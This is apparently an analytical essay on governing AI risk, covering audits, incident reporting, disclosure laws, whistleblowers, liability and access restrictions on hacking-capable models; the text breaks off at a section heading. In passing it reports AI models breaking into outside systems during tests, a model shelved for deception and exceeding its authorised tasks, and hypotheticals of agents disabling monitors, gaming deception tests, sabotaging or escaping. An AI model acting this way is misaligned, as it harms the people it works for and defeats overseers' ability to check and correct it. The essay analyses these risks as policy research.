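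Researchers have started to study a smaller form of disempowerment among chatbot users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes harmless deference, such as following a chatbot's advice on fixing a tap, from cases where relying on a chatbot distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgements that don't reflect their own values. Such cases could reveal early effects on individuals, but they don't show that people are losing influence over governments or markets.

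### Would societies repair the damage?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies sliding towards disaster with little meaningful opposition. In his view, they account for feedback that worsens problems but not for feedback that corrects them, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers AI threatens now are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's worker protections may help it absorb job losses, so people might lose influence in some places and keep it in others.

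He somewhat overstates what the two papers leave out. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and she asks when corrective feedback might no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution but expect AI-run security forces to make both less effective. They also argue that resistance is a competitive disadvantage, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

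The feedback formula shows why repair matters. Suppose *g* would be 1.2 if nobody intervened, and that society prevents some fraction of the further harm in each round. If it prevents half, *g* falls to 0.6 and the eventual total is 2.5*h*. If it prevents only a quarter, the total is 10*h*. If exhaustion and distrust reduce the fraction to a tenth, *g* is 1.08 and the harm grows without limit. The two sides disagree mainly about whether society could still repair damage effectively as the damage increased.

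Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring either, because resistance might prevent gradual disempowerment and still do a great deal of harm. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

Harms can also prompt regulation. Bales accepts that a dramatic AI accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms, and that a series of crises might make people warier of an AI takeover. He doubts that society would be better off overall, because the same crises would make it less able to act on what it had learned.

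Vredenburgh gives a more specific reason for doubt. A resilient system absorbs its early failures, as the banks did by lending to one another, so those failures may not lead to stricter rules until it is too late. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that harm from everyday AI use can build up without any single event clearly breaking a rule.

Even a cautious regulator could miss the danger by judging one system at a time. If each of 1,000 AI systems independently adds a 0.01% chance of collapse, each one looks acceptable, but together they add about 9.5%. Vredenburgh suggests testing the resilience of the whole, as central banks do when they calculate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

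### Could evidence count against these scenarios?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that the world is this complex, which is a reason to monitor it closely. That is fair, but it leaves open what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Worsening disruptions would fit the hypothesis, but a recovery could also fit it, as one of the temporary recoveries in her diagram. She leaves setting critical thresholds to later work.

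Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing how long hospitals or power companies take to recover from similar failures in different years. Recovery should become slower or more expensive if AI is reducing resilience. If recovery keeps getting faster as AI use spreads, the hypothesis loses support.

Gradual disempowerment is easier to test because Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. If workers' share of national income fell from 60% to 20% while governments remained just as responsive to voters, an important part of the theory would look wrong. But such a test might come too late to be much use as a warning.

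### Collapse and permanent loss

Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than earlier civilisations were, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a crisis could spread, but not why recovery would fail. Covid killed millions, yet most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted recovered.

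Sienicki and Sienicki add that survivors could recover without restoring today's institutions or technology, as long as they kept or rebuilt what they need for a viable future. A collapse that killed millions and took a century to repair would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

There is a stronger case that gradual disempowerment would be permanent, because the process removes the means of reversing it. After a war, the survivors can still farm, organise and form a government. If nobody needs people's work and their government no longer depends on their taxes or obedience, they may be comfortable but have no way to regain control.

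Delegating work to AI does not by itself produce that result. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep effective rights to make decisions, alternatives if a system fails them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital that uses AI for most diagnoses could go back to human diagnosis if it still trains doctors, but if it has closed its training programme, it might have nobody left who could do the work.

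## Which measures reduce both kinds of harm?

A hospital that still trains doctors can notice when its diagnostic software goes wrong, and can manage without it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) extend this idea to AI in general in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, arguing that safety depends both on how often a system makes errors and on whether people can still see those errors, challenge them, contain them and recover. Their perspective paper has no new data, but it suggests why one measure might reduce both present-day harms and catastrophes. People who find and fix faults sooner will limit the damage even if nobody predicted how bad it could get.

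Audits, incident reports, disclosure laws and whistleblower protections all aim to reduce both present-day harms and the risk of catastrophe. Testing before release and filtering dangerous material out of training data are meant to deal with faults before they reach the public. Liability works less directly, by making it expensive for a company to neglect the other measures.

### Audits

In an audit, people independent of a company examine it or its systems, ideally with access that the public lacks. Brauner and Chan point out that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and suggest that audits could also catch an AI system copying itself or escaping human control.

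The facial recognition audits are the best evidence that auditing changes products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions, which Raji and Buolamwini tested in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Nobody had measured earlier versions of those two companies' software, so the comparison can't show how much the audited companies would have improved without the audit.

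The companies may have fixed only what the auditors measured. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested both companies. *Two-Face* (2021) notes that later audits kept finding disparities. It also counts IBM's decision to stop developing facial recognition as an effect of such audits. But IBM announced it in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were probably not the only reason.

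Fixing only the audited task is a bigger problem for catastrophic risks. Someone can find a face classifier's remaining mistakes on other tasks by checking more photographs, but a model retrained to pass a test for deception may learn only to recognise the test.

Auditors therefore need different access for different faults. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they need at least black-box access, which lets them give a system inputs and see its outputs. They can then test the system itself instead of relying on the company's description, and such tests were enough to find the errors in facial recognition. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors often need more. With a model's weights, they can examine its internal activity or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. With internal documents,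 they can see how the company trained and tested the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would cover both kinds of harm. Auditors would look at misuse (including weapons development), unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm. They would examine the whole company, including its internal deployments. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, such as METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so the most reassuring audit is not yet available for models that could cause a catastrophe.

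Most practice in December 2025 was well below the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and tested a system only once, although companies keep changing their systems. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that companies "kind of write their own rules" about outside testing.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. An Illinois law goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of frontier developers, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports. California passed two laws on the standards and registration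 of auditors, but neither requires developers to have an audit, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

A bad audit could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Under one of the new California laws, for example, a voluntary audit can count in a company's favour if someone later sues it, although it doesn't settle the case. A careless company might therefore look for a lenient auditor.

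Auditors may also have reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. With only a handful of frontier developers, an auditor that offended one could lose much of its business. The proposal includes rules against shopping around for a favourable auditor and a public-interest body with the power to disqualify bad ones.

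### Reporting incidents and near misses

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

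The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of what went wrong to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and issues alerts. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. Accidents and crimes don't qualify, so the scheme mainly rewards people for reporting mistakes that did no great harm.

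Flying has become far safer since then, but it is hard to say how much reporting contributed. Regulators also approve aircraft designs and investigate crashes, and aircraft have improved.

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A shared reporting system might have let each company learn from the other's failures. However, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), no binding AI rules require developers to report near misses.

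Most current rules apply only after someone has suffered harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Gomez and colleagues found one exception in the Act, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. All four types of "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act also require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. A developer might see a model help someone design a weapon and never find out whether that person used it.

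To see which incidents such rules could miss, Gomez and colleagues built an eight-step procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They tried it on ten incidents, using the law as it stood in April 2026. The procedure escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. Working through the cases, they identified four weaknesses in current rules, and found models for fixing them in other fields:

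| Weakness | Example | Practice in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has to suffer harm first | A model gives help with a weapon, but its developer never learns the outcome | Countries must report even one case of smallpox |
| Officials assess each incident alone | Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent | EU banks must combine computer failures that have the same root cause |
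| Thresholds are too vague or too high | A data breach causes distress to 10,000 people but kills nobody | EU banks use several measurable thresholds, such as 10% of customers affected |
| Rules cover only sudden events | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Banks monitor fraud and escalate when losses pass a set limit |

The fraud example suggests how reporting could cover gradual harms. OpenAI's figure of 500,000 people is about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If the share rose to 0.09%, about 140,000 more people a week would show these risk factors, though perhaps no single conversation would look like a reportable incident. A rule requiring OpenAI to report any rise above, say, 0.08% would catch the change. But companies currently use different definitions, so they would first have to agree on what to count.

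Gomez and colleagues tested their own procedure, not the laws, and other assessors might have judged the ten cases differently. Still, one of the three discarded cases shows that a good filter is hard to design, since one that requires proof of AI's role can exclude worrying near misses. Indian authorities had broken up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the procedure discarded the case at its first step.

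Public databases have a similar gap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two databases that define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly rarely appear in them. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system themselves. Such people may not know that AI was involved or whom to tell. Williams and Scurrell cite a count of 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but consider such figures severe underestimates because legal thresholds for reporting are high and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

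Different harms need different kinds of reports. Officials need a low reporting threshold for common harms, and combined statistics that show trends. If a model is stolen or helps someone with a weapon, they need a call within hours, before anyone knows how much damage will follow.

### What the disclosure laws require

Several governments now require developers to reveal how they manage risk. The main laws differ in when they start and whether they involve outsiders:

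| Law | Starts | Main duties | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2027 | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries; report incidents | Yearly audit |
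| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Document the model; for the most capable models, also reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Usually an outside evaluation, under the code of practice |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the code, companies should look for severe risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The code is stricter than SB 53 about stolen models, since companies should report a serious security breach within five days.

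These laws address undisclosed use and claims that nobody can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The aim is to learn enough about the risks to write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

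The American laws do little about everyday harms. New York's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), has the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's. A family wrongly accused of fraud by an algorithm would learn nothing from a safety framework about risks on that scale. The EU Act covers more because it has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as decisions about welfare benefits, and a violation of fundamental rights can count as a serious incident. However, Gomez and colleagues found the fundamental rights category too vague to apply in practice, since a developer would first have to work out which of many legal obligations an AI system had breached.

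The laws may also miss some catastrophic risks. New York's applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and more efficient training could produce a dangerous model with fewer. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outside researchers may never see them. Confidentiality could encourage companies to be frank, as it does in aviation, but NASA publishes what it learns from aviation reports. Unless New York's officials do something similar, developers won't learn from each other's reports.

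Penalties are small for companies of this size. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, those fines would be about 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. The state does seem to intend to enforce the law. Its attorney general set up a unit to do so in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

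It is too early to tell whether any of these laws has made AI safer. California's is less than a year old. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to plan stronger measures after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting proposals, which are not yet law, include baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing during training as well as before release, wider incident reporting, and the power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

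### Protecting staff who report problems

Employees often know about a fault long before an auditor or regulator does, and for an internal model they may be the only people who know. Their willingness to report it depends partly on how people who spoke up before were treated.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

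The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company needs to stop employees from leaking security details or trade secrets. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining staff may now be more hesitant to talk to evaluators. Clear rules, agreed in advance, about what employees may tell evaluators would reduce that hesitation.

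Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. They therefore cover reports of many present-day harms, such as discrimination, but a company could take a catastrophic risk without breaking any law. SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who the law covers. The final version protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may not qualify.

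The law also covers employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague who can deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, which may understand the evidence better than a prosecutor would.

### Testing before release

Companies have always been free to release a model even when their tests find problems. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

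In September 2026, internal safety tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

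Both faults can cause harm at every scale. An AI agent that goes beyond its task might delete a customer's files today, and a more capable one with the same fault might disable the software that monitors it. Withholding such a model from the public prevents the first kind of harm and some of the ways the second could happen. OpenAI also gave something up by withholding the model, which makes the decision better evidence of a working safeguard than a published promise.

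It is still only one decision, which the company made under rules it could change. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it did better on the same tests, it may have been safer or better at recognising the tests.

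Rare, severe failures such as sabotage or escape also require earlier testing. Testing before release protects customers, but a model can do damage inside the company from the day its developers connect it to their systems. Developers would have to run the main tests for these failures before internal deployment and repeat them whenever they gave the model more access. A law that required a licence before release would also come too late unless it covered internal use.

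### Making developers pay for the risks they take

Requiring a company to compensate everyone it harms gives it a reason to prevent harm, but this incentive fails for catastrophes. No company could pay for a million deaths, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. A developer that cares only about money has little reason to reduce a risk of damages far beyond what it could pay, because it can't lose more than it has.

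In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm they can compensate and the developer's conduct also risked an uninsurable disaster. These damages would be for the disaster that might have happened, so the developer would in effect pay for it in advance, through smaller cases.

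Suppose a developer releases a model in a way that carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 million. If 1% of such releases lead to a successful lawsuit, the damages in each case must be 100 times larger to cover the expected loss:

```
expected loss per release  = $1 trillion / 1,000,000 = $1 million
punitive damages per case  = $1 million / 0.01       = $100 million
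```

Now suppose a better testing programme would cost $400,000 per release and halve the chance of both a lawsuit and a disaster. If an ordinary lawsuit costs the company $2 million, the programme saves only $10,000 in expected compensation, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it. With punitive damages of $100 million per case, the programme also saves $500,000 in expected damages and is worth buying.

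The scheme works only if the two harms share a cause. Suppose a $50,000 filter would also halve the number of lawsuits, by hiding the model's most embarrassing mistakes. The company would save the same $500,000 for much less money, but the chance of disaster would not change. Weil would therefore make damages heaviest in the kinds of cases where preventing the small harm would also do most to prevent the large one. To apply that rule, a court would have to decide which present-day harms share causes with catastrophes, and researchers still disagree about that.

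Courts would also have to estimate probabilities that nobody has measured, and modest changes to the estimates have enormous effects:

| Chance of a $1 trillion disaster | Share of such conduct that leads to a case | Punitive damages per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | $100 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | $1 billion |

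American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them to be available without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the victim in the example received $2 million in compensation, punitive damages of $100 million would be 50 times as much.

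Courts are only beginning to decide who pays for ordinary chatbot harms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him false information about a discount. Cases involving deaths are harder. A Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. According to CBS News, by September OpenAI was facing new lawsuits over a deadly school shooting in Canada.

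Proving what caused such a death is hard, because people who harm themselves or others usually have several reasons. One incident Gomez and colleagues studied was an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Their procedure excluded the case because it treated the AI as a missed chance to detect the danger rather than a cause of it. A court might see the company's duties differently. If judges find causation this hard to settle after a single death, they will find it even harder to estimate how likely the same conduct was to cause a catastrophe.

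Bankruptcy also limits the effect of liability. A developer with $30 million can't pay $100 million in damages, so it has less than a third of the intended incentive to take precautions. Weil therefore wants developers to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to insist on precautions. But according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted outside assessment they can use to price catastrophic AI risk, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI harms altogether. Reliable audits could provide that assessment, at least for the risks that auditors know how to measure.

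## When does restricting dangerous AI concentrate power?

Audits and liability are meant to make companies build their models more carefully, while other measures limit who can use a model. If a model can break into a bank's computers or help someone make a pathogen, the obvious precaution is to keep it away from most people. But that leaves the ability with a few, and if they alone control very powerful systems, they could cause a catastrophe themselves, such as an AI-enabled coup.

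Restricting access to a dangerous AI ability lowers the chance that somebody misuses it, because fewer people have it, but raises the chance that somebody who has it uses it to dominate everyone else. The risk of domination grows with the holders' advantage over the rest and with how long that advantage lasts.

Some precautions don't concentrate power. If a developer filters pathogen research out of a model's training data, nobody gets a model with that knowledge, unless the developer keeps an unfiltered version. Restrictions concentrate power most when they cover abilities that are useful to whoever has them, like hacking, and when nobody can overrule the people who decide who gets access.

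### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights avoids this kind of concentration. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists the benefits as more innovation, easier outside scrutiny, and less concentration of markets and decision-making. Researchers can study the model without asking its developer. Users can adapt it, and no supplier can change it or take it away. Leading open-weight models are also much cheaper to run than closed ones, according to The Decoder.

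The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't undo it. If people misuse a closed model, its developer can tighten the filters, ban the users or withdraw the model. But Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has lost control once thousands of people have copied the weights. Even limited sharing is risky. Meta gave Llama to researchers on request, and a week later somebody had leaked it online.

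Small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Bernardi and colleagues note that people have already used open-weight models to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

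### What a lag of a few months is worth

The effect of a restriction depends on how soon somebody publishes a model with the same ability. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. An estimate from October 2025 put the lag at about three months.

The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

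These estimates depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions may have ended up in the models' training data. Open-weight models may be even further behind unreleased systems.

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

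Uren agrees with them, and argues that progress in open models undercuts the case for restricting access. That goes too far, because a few months can be worth a lot to someone who uses them well. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 serious flaws in their software. One has a restricted model and fixes 20% of its remaining flaws each month. The other has no access and fixes 2%. When an equally capable open model comes out, attackers can search for whatever is left:

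| Months before the open model | Flaws left, with access | Flaws left, without access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 512 | 941 |
| 7 | 210 | 868 |
| 12 | 69 | 785 |

Even a three-month restriction would let the first hospital fix almost half its flaws, but the second would be nearly as exposed as before, however long the restriction lasted.

A short lag also limits how much power a restriction can concentrate. A group with sole access to a hacking model for six months is less dangerous than one that has it for ten years, although six months might be enough for people who already had a plan. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, keeping the restricted one from small hospitals no longer protects anyone.

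Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions also weaken because training keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule against models above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to more and more small developers, and someday perhaps to individuals. A government would need power over all of them to enforce it.

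### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Epoch AI later confirmed that the model was well ahead of the trend in building cyberattacks.

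Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

A good argument for starting with large suppliers is that when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Mythos. Anthropic reported that after a month the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws.

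Organisations with their own old or unusual software gained much less. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026) questioned whether the protection would reach developing countries' community banks, microfinance lenders and mobile-money operators, many of which can't afford to build similar defences. These organisations were already vulnerable. In 2024 a ransomware attack on one technology provider disrupted payments at nearly 300 small Indian institutions.

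European governments were mostly left out too. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, The Decoder reported. The German agency had not been able to test the model. The EU's own cybersecurity agency was about to get access in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to one of its new models, IAPP reported, an alternative the Commission had only because Anthropic had a rival.

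In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 with access were well under 1% of that number. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In October it launched an expanded scheme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

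Anthropic's criteria were sensible. For most of the partners in June, for example, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a private company was deciding whose computers would be safer first, and the customers of a small rural bank had no say in the decision.

### Who checks the licensor?

A government could make these decisions instead, but then it would hold the power. President Trump took a step in this direction on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models are "covered", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers could then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before any other trusted partner, and the government would help choose those partners.

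The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which could benefit the kind of American organisation that Anthropic had first passed over. It expressly did not create mandatory licensing, and it gave nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had released that week. It ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials said they feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded by cutting off access for all users.

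Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 was available again by 1 July. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

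Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system. Conner points out that the administration had not published the framework the order called for, so it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner had described the danger in an earlier article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. In Conner's hypothetical examples, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or they could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

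The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Without published standards, outsiders would find it hard to tell a genuine security decision from a punishment.

The legal limits are also uncertain. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. The Commerce Department based the June directive on export control law. Rozenshtein considered that authority plausible, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Anthropic and the government resolved the dispute through talks, so the next developer still doesn't know what the law allows.

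Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

Such checks would be useful even if nobody intended to abuse the system. Leicht's *Locked Down* attributes the recent moves towards central control to innocuous company decisions and government improvisation rather than a plot. Predictable rules would also make restrictions more effective. War on the Rocks warns that each unexpected withdrawal could push customers towards Chinese models that are nearly as good and cheaper. If those models have open weights, neither governments nor developers can withdraw downloaded copies.

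### When secrecy is justified

Checking a developer or a licensor requires information, some of which would help attackers. An attacker learns little from a report that a model can break into poorly defended networks, but far more from the exact wording that gets past the model's filters or the location of an unfixed flaw. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous, unlike a flaw that becomes harmless once everyone has installed the fix.

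Publishing a fix for a software flaw can reveal the flaw to attackers. Changes to the Firefox browser's code, for example, become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used such changes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver updates quickly as well as find flaws.

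For many of the flaws that Mythos had found and nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its written description of the flaw. In practice, nobody can work out the description from the code, so the details stay secret. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the company has not changed it. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

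Anthropic has also separated general information from dangerous details in its work on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It published a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, but asked researchers to submit actual jailbreaks to the company for review.

Auditors with confidential access, like METR's staff at Anthropic, can examine details that would be unsafe to publish, then report only their conclusions, which are of little use to attackers. This works as a check only if the company can't block unfavourable findings or choose which evidence the auditors see.

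None of this justifies keeping the whole US framework secret. The government has reason to hide its test questions, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and escape the "covered" label. But an attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing who decides, how long they have, or how a company can challenge the decision.

### Ways to restrict AI without concentrating as much power

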